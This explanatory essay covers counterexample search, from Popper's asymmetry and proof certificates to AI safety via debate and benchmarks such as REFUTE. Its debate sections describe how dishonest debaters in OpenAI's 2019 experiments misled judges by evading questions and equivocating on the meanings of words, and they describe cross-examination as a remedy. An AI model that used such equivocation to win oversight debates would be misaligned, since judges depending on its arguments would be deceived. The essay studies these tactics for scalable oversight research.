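# Refuting and Confirming General Claims by Adversarial Search for Counterexamples

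## Why one case can refute a general claim and no list of cases can confirm it

A general claim is about a whole class of cases, such as "no input makes this program crash" or "this drug helps at least four patients in five". Adversarial search for counterexamples is a method for deciding whether to accept such a claim when nobody can prove it. One party makes the claim, a second party earns a reward for showing that it is false, and a judge rules between them. If the second party fails, the claim stands. AI safety researchers study the method because AI models now produce more claims than people can check, and a second model can look for the counterexamples. The method relies on the fact that a single case can refute a claim about every case, but no list of agreeing cases can prove one. The Riemann hypothesis, which was the best-known open problem in mathematics until November 2026, illustrates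 both points.

### Trillions of zeros and one proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. A zero of the function is an input at which its value is 0. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero lies in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The strip contains infinitely many zeros, and the hypothesis is that they all have real part exactly 1/2, so that they lie on a single vertical line. One zero elsewhere in the strip would refute the hypothesis. Anyone told where it was could confirm it by computing the function around a small loop that enclosed the point and stayed clear of the line.

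Nobody has found a zero off the critical line. According to the survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), searches had covered 15 zeros in 1903, 1,041 by the mid-1930s and 1.5 billion in 1986. Platt and Trudgian (2020) reported the most careful large computation in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3 \cdot 10^{12}$*, where the number is a height, or distance up the line. Their program moved along the line and counted the places where a version of the zeta function changes sign, each of which marks a zero. They then used a method of Alan Turing's to find the total number of zeros in the critical strip up to that height. The two counts agreed, so no zero in that range was off the line. The computation took about 7.5 million core hours and covered the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. They ran it partly to repeat earlier searches, because it was unclear how those had kept rounding errors from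 accumulating.

*The Riemann Hypothesis* describes such computations as overwhelming evidence. Perhaps they are, but in the same paper Platt and Trudgian also mention a false claim about primes that holds over a far longer run than the zeros have provided. The claim is that π(x), the number of primes up to x, is always below li(x), the logarithmic integral, which is a standard estimate of that number. Jan Büthe showed that this is true for every x from 2 to 10^19, but J. E. Littlewood had proved in 1914 that the difference between the two changes sign infinitely often. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson, in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* (2000), put a failure near 1.4 × 10^316, which is too far to reach by checking numbers in order.

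On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. The proof covers all the zeros at once, yet it is shorter than a Lean verification that covered only some of them. A week earlier theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, had passed on the figures from that project, which verified the hypothesis only up to height 10^8, about 1/30,000 of the height Platt and Trudgian reached. It took 240 million lines, or 66 million without blank lines and documentation.

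### Popper's asymmetry

The Riemann hypothesis is a universal claim, a claim that every case meeting certain conditions has a certain property, or in symbols, that for every x, if C(x) then P(x). In the hypothesis, the condition is being a non-trivial zero and the property is having real part 1/2. A counterexample is a case that meets the conditions but lacks the property, so that C(x) holds and P(x) does not. The claim about the drug is statistical. It concerns a share, rate or average, so one patient whom the drug fails to help does not refute it.

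Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on the idea that observations can refute a universal claim but cannot verify it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959), he traced this asymmetry to the logical form of universal claims. Singular statements, which report on particular things at particular places and times, never entail a universal statement, but they can contradict one. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes the claim by pure deduction, since if all swans were white, this one would be too. The reverse holds for claims that something exists, so one black swan verifies "there is a black swan", and no number of white swans refutes it.

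Popper called a theory that has passed hard tests "corroborated". He meant this as a report on its performance so far, and he denied that it made the theory probably true. Many philosophers reject that denial. A Bayesian, who treats belief as a matter of probabilities that evidence raises or lowers, would normally count each zero found on the line as at least slight support for the claim. But neither side thinks that agreeing cases entail the claim, which is all the asymmetry requires. People often forget that Popper also required a refuting effect to be one that others could reproduce, so a stray report that conflicted with a theory was not enough. Even on his account, then, the refutation is only as secure as the agreement that the bird is a swan and is black.

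He made an exception for universal statements that cover a finite class, such as all the people now alive, because in principle one could verify these by checking every member. In practice, the asymmetry between refuting and confirming remains when the class is too large to check.

### Short certificates

The claim that a logical formula is true for every setting of its 300 true-or-false variables can be refuted by a single setting that makes the formula false. A computer can check such a setting at once by substituting the 300 values into the formula. To confirm the claim case by case, the computer would have to try all 2^300 settings, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

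The setting that makes the formula false is a certificate, meaning evidence short enough to check that settles whether a claim is true. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. A certificate counts as short if its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The question "is this universal claim true?" belongs to coNP whenever each case has a short description and a computer can test it quickly, because a counterexample certifies the "no".

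For many formulas, a "yes" also has a short certificate, a proof that avoids checking all 2^300 settings. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979) that some proof system gives a short proof of every formula that is true under all settings exactly if NP and coNP are the same class. Most complexity theorists expect that no such system exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then in any proof system some true claims about finitely many cases have shortest proofs that are too long for anyone to read, even though every false claim of the same kind has a refutation that fits on a page.

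A general claim can sometimes be confirmed without checking every case. For example, a prime number n satisfies the claim "No whole number between 1 and n divides n." A single divisor would refute this claim, but trying every candidate is infeasible when n has hundreds of digits. Vaughan Pratt showed in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) that every true claim of this form has a short proof.

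His method works as follows for a small prime such as 31. Subtracting 1 gives 30, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. The certificate includes a helper number, here 3, and the checker does four calculations. Dividing 3^30 by 31 leaves remainder 1. Dividing 3^15, 3^10 and 3^6, whose exponents are 30 divided by each prime factor, leaves remainders 30, 25 and 16. Since none of these is 1, 3^30 is the first power of 3 to leave remainder 1, so the first thirty powers leave thirty different remainders. Each remainder shares no factor greater than 1 with 31, because multiplying it by further 3s eventually leads back to 1. The only nonzero remainders possible are the numbers from 1 to 30, so the thirty remainders must include all of them. The checker has therefore shown that no number from 2 to 30 divides 31 without trying any of them as a divisor.

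The argument assumes that 2, 3 and 5 are themselves prime, so the full certificate contains a smaller certificate of the same kind for each factor, down to 2, which needs none. Pratt showed that the whole bundle stays short however large the prime. It may still be hard to find, since whoever writes it has to factor n − 1. (Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena later made certificates unnecessary for this question: their *PRIMES is in P*, from 2004, gives a fast method that decides whether any number is prime.)

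### Machine-checked proofs, and where they run out

Like Pratt's certificate for a prime, a formal proof of a universal claim is a finite text that settles every case, and a person can check it without knowing how anyone found it. This is why mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis; Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported one in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs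 that, given set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

Checking the proof took little time compared with discovering it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker processed the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. The certificate was also soon shortened. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, and six checkers accepted it the next day. A certificate can establish that a claim is true without explaining why, and human understanding of this proof was much further behind. Rubinstein's guide to the argument ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

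Proof has limits even in mathematics. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, some true universal claims about the whole numbers have no proof. A proof checker also verifies only the formal statement it is given, so people have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. Number theorists had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis.

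Most general claims outside mathematics can't be proved. Consider "no user can trick this AI model into explaining how to make a nerve agent". A proof would need agreed definitions of "trick" and "explain" and axioms about users, and none of these exist. Engineers prove theorems about mathematical models of programs and bridges, but the claim that such a model is accurate in every situation that will arise is another general claim without a proof. A counterexample could still refute any of these claims, and for the AI model one transcript in which it gives the recipe would be enough.

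### Rewarding a critic

For most universal claims, a counterexample is the only one of the two certificates likely to be found, so it makes sense to reward someone for looking for one. The proposer is the person or model that makes and defends the claim. The critic is the person or model rewarded for showing that the claim is false. An objection is the critic's statement that the claim fails, together with the alleged counterexample or flaw. The judge, a person or a weaker model, rules on the dispute. In the simplest scheme, the critic gains a point and the proposer loses one if the judge upholds the objection, and otherwise the proposer gains a point and the critic loses one. A procedure in which two sides argue before a judge whose ruling determines their rewards is called debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models this way, with a human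 as judge. The proposal was meant to do more than find single counterexamples, since longer exchanges can also deal with claims that have several quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that...").

The judge can be much weaker than the proposer and the critic. Suppose the proposer claims that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is prime. A judge with pencil and paper could not realistically find a divisor. The critic offers the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, and the judge multiplies them to check. Frank Nelson Cole presented this factorisation to the American Mathematical Society in 1903 and is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding it, but the multiplication takes only a few minutes. If the number had been prime, a judge who multiplied correctly would have rejected any factors the critic offered. A proposer who expects to face a critic as good as Cole therefore does best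 to claim only what is true.

The claim stands unless the critic refutes it, so the judge rules for the proposer if the critic produces nothing. Mathematicians use the opposite default. They have treated the Riemann hypothesis as unproved for 167 years, however many cases computers have checked. Their rule is very safe, but outside mathematics it would leave us with almost nothing to accept. A default in favour of the claim lets us act on claims that nobody can prove, but Popper's asymmetry makes a ruling for the proposer less conclusive than a refutation. A genuine counterexample settles the dispute permanently once the judge has checked it, whereas a ruling for the proposer shows only that this critic, with this much time and skill, did not persuade this judge. The critic may have missed a counterexample, or the judge may have failed to recognise one.

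The record of a failed search does not by itself distinguish true claims from false ones. "Every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2" has passed more than twelve trillion checks but remains unproven. "π(x) is always below li(x)" is false, even though it holds up to 10^19. A judge who knew only those records would have accepted both claims under the default rule. When does a claim's survival under this rule show that it is true?

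## Stating the claim so that a counterexample can be recognised

A claim can survive a search merely because nobody could say what would count against it. Before a critic starts searching, the proposer should put the claim in the form "every x that meets conditions H has property P". The judge can then test an alleged counterexample by checking whether x meets H and lacks P. The number 9 refutes "every odd number above 1 is prime" because it is odd, above 1 and not prime. The number 8 is not prime either, but it doesn't refute the claim because it is even.

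### Rewriting a loose claim

Suppose a proposer claims that "statins are safe in the elderly". Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. A critic then finds the record of a 78-year-old woman who took one and developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. The proposer could reply that the claim did not cover her statin, that her dose was too high, that she was also taking an antibiotic that raises statin levels, or that "safe" never meant "free of all risk". Each reply is reasonable, and the judge has no grounds to reject any of them, because the claim left all four matters open.

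The first step in rewriting the claim is to decide what x stands for, which could be a drug or a patient. If x is a drug, a counterexample is a drug that harms too many people, so someone has to set a threshold. It is simpler to let x be one person's first year of treatment. The conditions H should list the drugs covered, because seven statins are on sale in the United States and Bayer withdrew an eighth, cerivastatin, in 2001 after patients died of rhabdomyolysis. H should also replace "elderly" with "aged 75 or over on the day of the first dose", require a dose that the label allows, and include a written list of other medicines that the patient must not be taking.

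"Safe" has to be defined by something a person could look up. One version of P is that no blood test during the year shows creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle, at more than 40 times the laboratory's upper limit. This wording avoids "caused" because doctors could argue for a long time about whether a statin caused one woman's illness. Older people also get rhabdomyolysis after falling and lying on the floor for hours, so H should exclude anyone who had a fall or a serious injury in the week before the test.

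Anyone with the patient's date of birth, pharmacy record, hospital notes and laboratory report could now check an alleged counterexample. But the new claim is almost certainly false, because rhabdomyolysis occasionally occurs in people who take statins exactly as prescribed. The proposer probably meant that it happens to fewer than, say, one such patient in 10,000. That is a statistical claim, which a single patient cannot refute, and it is better to discover this before the search than after the critic has asked for the reward.

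### What refutes each kind of claim

| Form of the claim | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | No file smaller than 1 MB crashes this program | One such file that crashes it |
| All cases, with listed exceptions | Every bird species can fly except the 60 on this list | One flightless species missing from the list |
| For every x there is a y | Whichever nurse falls ill, some colleague could take over all her shifts | One nurse, plus a demonstration that no colleague could do it |
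| From some point on | Beyond some number, π(x) is always below li(x) | A proof that failures occur beyond every number |
| Most cases | Most patients who take this drug improve | A full count in which half or fewer improve, or a random sample that makes this very likely |
| Generic | Birds fly | Nothing agreed, so the proposer has to restate it |

A claim that something holds "from some point on" is hard to refute because the proposer can always move the point. In the table's example, π(x) < li(x) fails near 1.4 × 10^316, but the point might lie further out. Littlewood's theorem refutes the claim by showing that the inequality fails for arbitrarily large x. A judge should ask the proposer to name the point in advance, so that one failure beyond it is enough to refute the claim.

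Generics are sentences such as "ravens are black", which generalise about a kind without specifying how many of its members have the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples showing that generics do not mean "all", "most" or "some". People accept "ravens are black" although some ravens are albino, which rules out "all". They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "books are paperbacks" although more than 80% of books are, which rules out "most". The books example also rules out "some", since some books are paperbacks. People also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although only female ducks lay eggs.

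Theorists have not agreed on what makes a generic true. One family of theories appeals to what is normal for the kind, so "tigers have stripes" is true because a tiger would have stripes if things went normally for it. That works badly for "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", since carrying the virus is not normal for a mosquito. Another view is that enough members must have the property, but *Genericity* (Cohen, 2022) describes how hard it is to say how many is enough. On Cohen's own account, a generic can be true if the property is more common in the kind than in comparable kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to make "humans are autistic" true, because autism is more common in humans than in other mammals. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) describes theories on which people accept a generic because it is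 useful to believe, as a warning about dangerous mosquitoes is.

Suppose a critic answers "birds fly" with the kakapo, a flightless parrot. The critic is right about the kakapo, but the proposer can reply that generics allow exceptions, so the judge cannot decide whether the claim has been refuted. *Difference is resource, not failure* says that about 60 of nearly 10,000 bird species are flightless, and argues that "birds fly" still needs qualifying whenever its truth is at stake. The proposer can make the claim refutable by listing the exceptions or stating the share of species that fly.

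*Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that an important class of scientific generalisations, which philosophers usually read as laws that hold "other things being equal", are generics. Medical findings are often stated as generics too, and readers disagree about how broadly they apply. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate the breadth of 18 findings from psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople took the generic versions to apply more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them broader still. Putting a finding in the past tense ("statins reduced...") lowered its rated breadth by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. When an AI proposer summarises a trial, the judge should therefore ask whether the claim is about the patients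 in the trial or about everyone.

### Why the two sides have to take turns

A judge cannot check a counterexample to the table's claim about nurses at a glance. Suppose a ward has 40 nurses who each work five shifts a week. The critic says that none of Ana's 39 colleagues could replace her. This is also a universal claim, and the proposer can refute it by naming one colleague who could take all five of her shifts. The proposer names Ben. That answer is a universal claim about the five shifts, so the critic can refute it with one shift that Ben couldn't take. The critic picks Thursday night, when Ben is already on duty in another ward. The judge checks Ben's schedule for Thursday night and rules for the critic.

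The exchange took three moves, and the judge looked up one entry in the rota. Without the debaters, the judge might have had to look up 7,800 entries (40 nurses, 39 possible replacements for each, five shifts). This shortcut depends on both sides choosing well. If another colleague, Carla, was free for all of Ana's shifts, the proposer lost by picking the wrong name, even though the claim may have been true.

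Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, accept this drawback. In one of their examples, two AI agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob can answer that an express service takes only two weeks. But if Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting to Bali, she should have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. This rule would be strange in a conversation between friends, but it keeps the debate to a single line of argument and does not disadvantage a perfect player, who would have proposed Hawaii at the start.

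If play is optimal, meaning that a side with a winning move always makes one, each extra turn lets the same judge settle claims with one more quantifier ("for every" or "there is"). A debate with a single move, made by the proposer, covers NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a short certificate. If the number of moves may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate decides every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that it is much larger than either.

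The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question q as a chain of alternating quantifiers:

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \cdots\ J(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

J is a condition that a computer can check quickly. The proposer chooses a value at each ∃ ("there is"), the critic chooses one at each ∀ ("for every"), and the judge checks J at the end. If the whole chain is true, the proposer can choose a value at every turn so that J holds at the end, whatever the critic chooses, and if the chain is false, the critic can choose values so that J fails, whatever the proposer chooses.

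Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with a count of primes. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2^30, which is about a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. Subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the critic picks a wrong one. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

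The judge can decide a debate by reading only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that every PSPACE question has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length. One side writes out a whole computation, and the other points to one step that does not follow. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of a billion steps, this is about 33 bits.

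These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power. It describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. In all of this work, a statement keeps the same meaning throughout the debate.

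### How debaters escaped in 2019

People do not reliably keep their meanings fixed, as a team at OpenAI found when it tested debate on human volunteers and contractors in 2019. In the set-up that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A typical problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In the early debates, which had few rules, even very capable judges who spent about an hour did not reliably pick the right answer.

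The dishonest debaters often won by evading questions. One debater, asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density varied within the ice, pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The team then made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and argue about one disputed claim at a time, which exposed a problem with the claims themselves.

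One debater argued that once the trapped air has escaped, the iceberg floats lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the escaping air makes room for it and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but no increase occurs. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. In general, the trick needs a statement with one reading that is true but does not support the conclusion and another that supports the conclusion but is false. The judge could not simply punish vagueness, because arguments were limited to 250 characters and the honest debater was sometimes vague too.

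An image-classification experiment by Irving and colleagues gives an idea of how much a liar gains from this freedom. The judge was a classifier that saw only four pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing those pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to oppose it. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest side won on 85.2% of the images. When the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest side won on only 59.7%. With six pixels, the figures were 88.9% and 74.4%.

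### Questioning separate copies

The OpenAI team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no record of what happened after the statement, so it has no basis for choosing the answer that would help the debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different procedure, pointing to one faulty step in a written computation.

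Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the false claim that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dishonest debater says that five of them are no greater than 10, and could defend that number by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first count, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each list is correct on some reading, but 5 is counted twice.

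Before choosing which part to attack, the critic asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is no, the range contains only one prime, 7, and the critic attacks the "two". If the answer is yes, the ranges overlap and the critic attacks the addition. If different copies give different answers, the critic shows the judge the contradiction. The rules have to let the critic attack how the parts of an argument fit together as well as the parts themselves. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer the stated claims support.

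In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, where a certificate for a "yes" can be exponentially long. Such a certificate is too long to fit in a transcript, but if all copies of a debater answer consistently, their answers in effect fix the certificate in advance, and the critic can ask to see any part of it. In practice, Barnes and colleagues said that the method seemed to help in several examples, but they gave no success rates.

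The method assumes that the copies cannot communicate and that each debater can predict what the other's copies will say, which is plausible if both debaters are the same AI model. Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited power, so a dishonest one can offer a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, and asking what the words mean does not solve that problem. The team also worried about training, because a dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another but be unpredictable to an opponent who thinks exactly as they do. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, or stable pair of strategies.

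A copy might also evade a question by saying that it "is framed in the wrong way". The team hoped that if a copy refused to commit to a claim, the debater could not then use that claim, because the critic would quote the refusal. One reader of the post worried instead that a critic could ask a question so obscure that two honest copies would answer it differently.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team tried substitutes. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate could go back to the point where the disputed term first appeared, which required good faith on both sides. Barnes and Christiano describe another version in which the question goes to a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

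### What to fix before the search

The two sides can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on the wording before either knows which reading will help its case. For the claim about statins, they would first settle which drugs, doses, patients and treatment dates it covers. They should close the list of exceptions when the search begins. If the proposer adds an exception after seeing a counterexample, the result is a new claim, and the critic has still refuted the old one.

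They should also agree before the search on what evidence counts. A pharmacy record shows that the woman collected her tablets but not that she swallowed them, so they need to decide whether the record is enough. They also need to decide whether a single blood test is enough, because a critic who finds a case with one test has wasted the search if the judge wanted two.

The budget limits the critic's time, the records the critic may see and the number of objections allowed. Without fixed limits, the proposer can declare the search over whenever it suits them, or the critic can delay the ruling indefinitely.

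Finally, the sides need to know who will rule, by what date, and what happens if the judge cannot decide. It helps if someone other than the judge answers questions about wording. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano used a "question-definer", who explained what the original problem meant but saw neither the debate nor the answer. For the statin claim, a doctor in that role could decide whether a stumble on the stairs counts as a fall without knowing which side the decision would help.

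## Searching for counterexamples, and how well AI models do it

Once the two sides agree on the wording and the budget, the critic must decide where to look. Search methods differ mainly in how much they use the content of the claim. In the simplest, the critic tries cases at random and needs to know only which cases the claim's conditions allow. In the most demanding, the critic reads the argument for the claim, picks out the step most likely to be wrong, and builds a case where that step fails.

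### Five ways to search

Suppose a short program receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 2,147,483,647, and returns (a + b)/2, dropping any fraction. The claim that the result always lies between a and b is false. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Joshua Bloch reported in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) that Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years.

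Random search finds the bug almost at once, since about half of all pairs have a sum that is too large. Suppose the first failing pair is 1,512,004,377 and 1,903,220,518. Their sum is 3,415,224,895, which the computer stores as −879,742,401, and the program returns −439,871,200. Random search is a good first choice when failures may be common and each test takes little compute.

Exhaustive search tests every case in order, usually starting with the smallest. It does badly here because the first failure comes when both numbers are 1,073,741,824. Testing all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 takes about a million runs and finds no failure. Reaching the first one takes more than 10^18 pairs, or about 36 years at a billion pairs a second. But if the program used 8-bit numbers, from 0 to 127, there would be only 16,384 pairs, and a search that found no failure among them would prove the claim. Exhaustive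 search also suits bugs that appear in tiny cases. For example, many programs crash on an empty list, which a generator of random long lists may never produce.

Property-based testing adds a second stage to random search. The critic writes down the property, and a tool such as QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes released in 2000, generates random cases and tests each one. When a case fails, the tool "shrinks" it by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail. In the example, it might first replace 1,512,004,377 with 0. The program then gives a correct answer, so the tool discards that change. Halving the number to 756,002,188 still produces a failure, so the tool keeps that change and continues. It stops at 244,263,130 and 1,903,220,518, because lowering either number by 1 makes the failure disappear. Their sum is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest number the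 program can store. Shrinking is worth the extra work whenever somebody else has to understand the counterexample or repair the fault.

Now suppose that the program fails only when a is 1,046,527. A random search would need about two billion tries on average to find that value. A solver such as Z3 treats the claim as a set of equations and searches for values that meet the conditions but break the property. It uses deduction to rule out huge groups of values at once. A related tool, KLEE, derives the equations from the program by running it with symbols in place of numbers and recording the conditions for taking each branch. If the solver shows that the equations have no solution, it has proved the claim. Solvers are the right choice for rare failures in small, exactly specified systems. They can run out of time on programs with many loops, and they only work on claims that someone has formalised.

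The last method is to read. A programmer who sees that the code adds before it halves will ask how large the sum can get, and can confirm the answer with one test. When a claim is in ordinary prose, or each case takes a lot of work to examine, reading may be the only practical method. A critic of the statin claim might notice that the supporting trial excluded people with kidney disease and ask for their records first. But a reader who overlooks a flaw gets no sign of having missed it. People who look for bugs therefore often combine methods, reading the code to guess what kind of input will break it and then generating such inputs at random.

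### REFUTE

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, February 2025) introduced REFUTE, a test of how well AI models search for counterexamples. Each of its 324 items pairs a programming contest problem with an incorrect program that somebody submitted as a solution. The claim to refute is that the program gives the right output for every input the problem allows. The model has to write a short script that prints an input on which the program fails. A checking program confirms that the input is legal, and an automated judge then compares the incorrect program's output with that of a correct solution, so scoring needs no human opinion.

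The team started with 647 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It dropped 152 that needed a special grader, for example because several outputs were acceptable, and 92 that were too easy. For each of the remaining 403, it chose one wrong program. It strongly preferred programs that had passed all the official tests before another contestant found an input that broke them, followed by those that had passed many tests before failing. The median program in the final set had passed 17 tests.

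A further filter removed programs whose errors random testing could find. The team showed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the problem statement, but not the wrong program, and asked for a script that generated random inputs. The team ran each script for up to a minute. The scripts found counterexamples to 58 programs, which the team removed. It also removed 21 programs whose authors had planted code that failed only on one unlikely constant, apparently to bait rivals who earn points by breaking other people's programs.

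Sinha and colleagues then tested five models. They used each model's contest rating to estimate how many of the problems it could solve, rather than measuring this.

| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Counterexamples found, from the prompt alone | The same, when the model could run code | Random search with the correct solution available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | not tested |
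| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no estimate | 0.9% | 2.5% | 7.7% |

Without the correct solution, every model found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the programs in every prompting and code-running set-up. Showing o3-mini the correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%. With a correct program, a model can confirm that an input is a counterexample, but it still has to work out which inputs to try.

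The last column shows how much a mechanical search can add. Here the model read the faulty program and wrote a generator of random inputs, and a computer ran the faulty and correct programs on those inputs until their outputs differed. DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models at solving problems, got the study's best score this way. When the models had to write their own slow but simple solution for comparison, on average 35% of the searches ended with an input that was not a counterexample, and in most of those cases the model's solution was wrong.

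The headline comparison, under 9% against almost half, makes finding errors look harder than it usually is. The team selected wrong programs whose errors were hard to find, discarding those that random tests exposed, but did not similarly select problems that were hard to solve. The gap was also much smaller for the two weaker solvers with estimates in the table, and only two percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

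All five models are now far out of date. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), who also trained a small model for the task, ran a newer test of the same kind in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. Six DeepSeek and Gemini models refuted between 42% and 58% of its 201 false statements from undergraduate mathematics at the first attempt. Those scores are not directly comparable with REFUTE's because the statements were selected in the opposite way, with the team including only those that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already refuted while they were building the test.

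### Making false statements out of theorems

Training a model to find counterexamples takes a large supply of false claims, and textbooks contain few. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, manufactured them from theorems. If a theorem says that every x with properties H₁ and H₂ also has property C, they delete H₁. The shortened statement is false if H₁ was really needed, and a counterexample is an x that has H₂ and lacks C:

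$$\exists x:\ H_2(x) \land \neg C(x)$$

One of their theorems concerns sequences of whole numbers in which each term from the fifth on follows the rule x(n) = x(n−1) − x(n−2) + x(n−3) − x(n−4). It says that if x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. With these values, the rule makes x(14) equal to x(13) + 103, so the theorem is true. Without the condition on x(13) it is false. One counterexample is the sequence that repeats every ten terms, with x(10) to x(19) equal to −267, 211, 375, 420, 523, 267, −211, −375, −420 and −523.

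The method produced 575,000 candidates from about 322,000 theorems. Some candidates are still true, because a theorem may not need every condition its proof uses. The team first removed conditions that the proof did not use, but it could confirm a candidate was false only by finding a counterexample.

Two small models worked on each candidate. Qwen3 8B proposed a counterexample in ordinary language, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B tried to write a formal proof that it worked, and Lean checked the proof. The team then trained both models on their successes and repeated the cycle. On hard candidates the models had no successes to learn from, so the team added an easier target, which was to prove that the proposal violated the deleted condition H₁. Any true counterexample must violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A proposal earned 0.8 points for a checked proof of the full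 target and 0.2 for a checked proof of the easier one. In the example, a sequence with x(13) = 420 would earn the 0.2 even if it broke the rule somewhere else.

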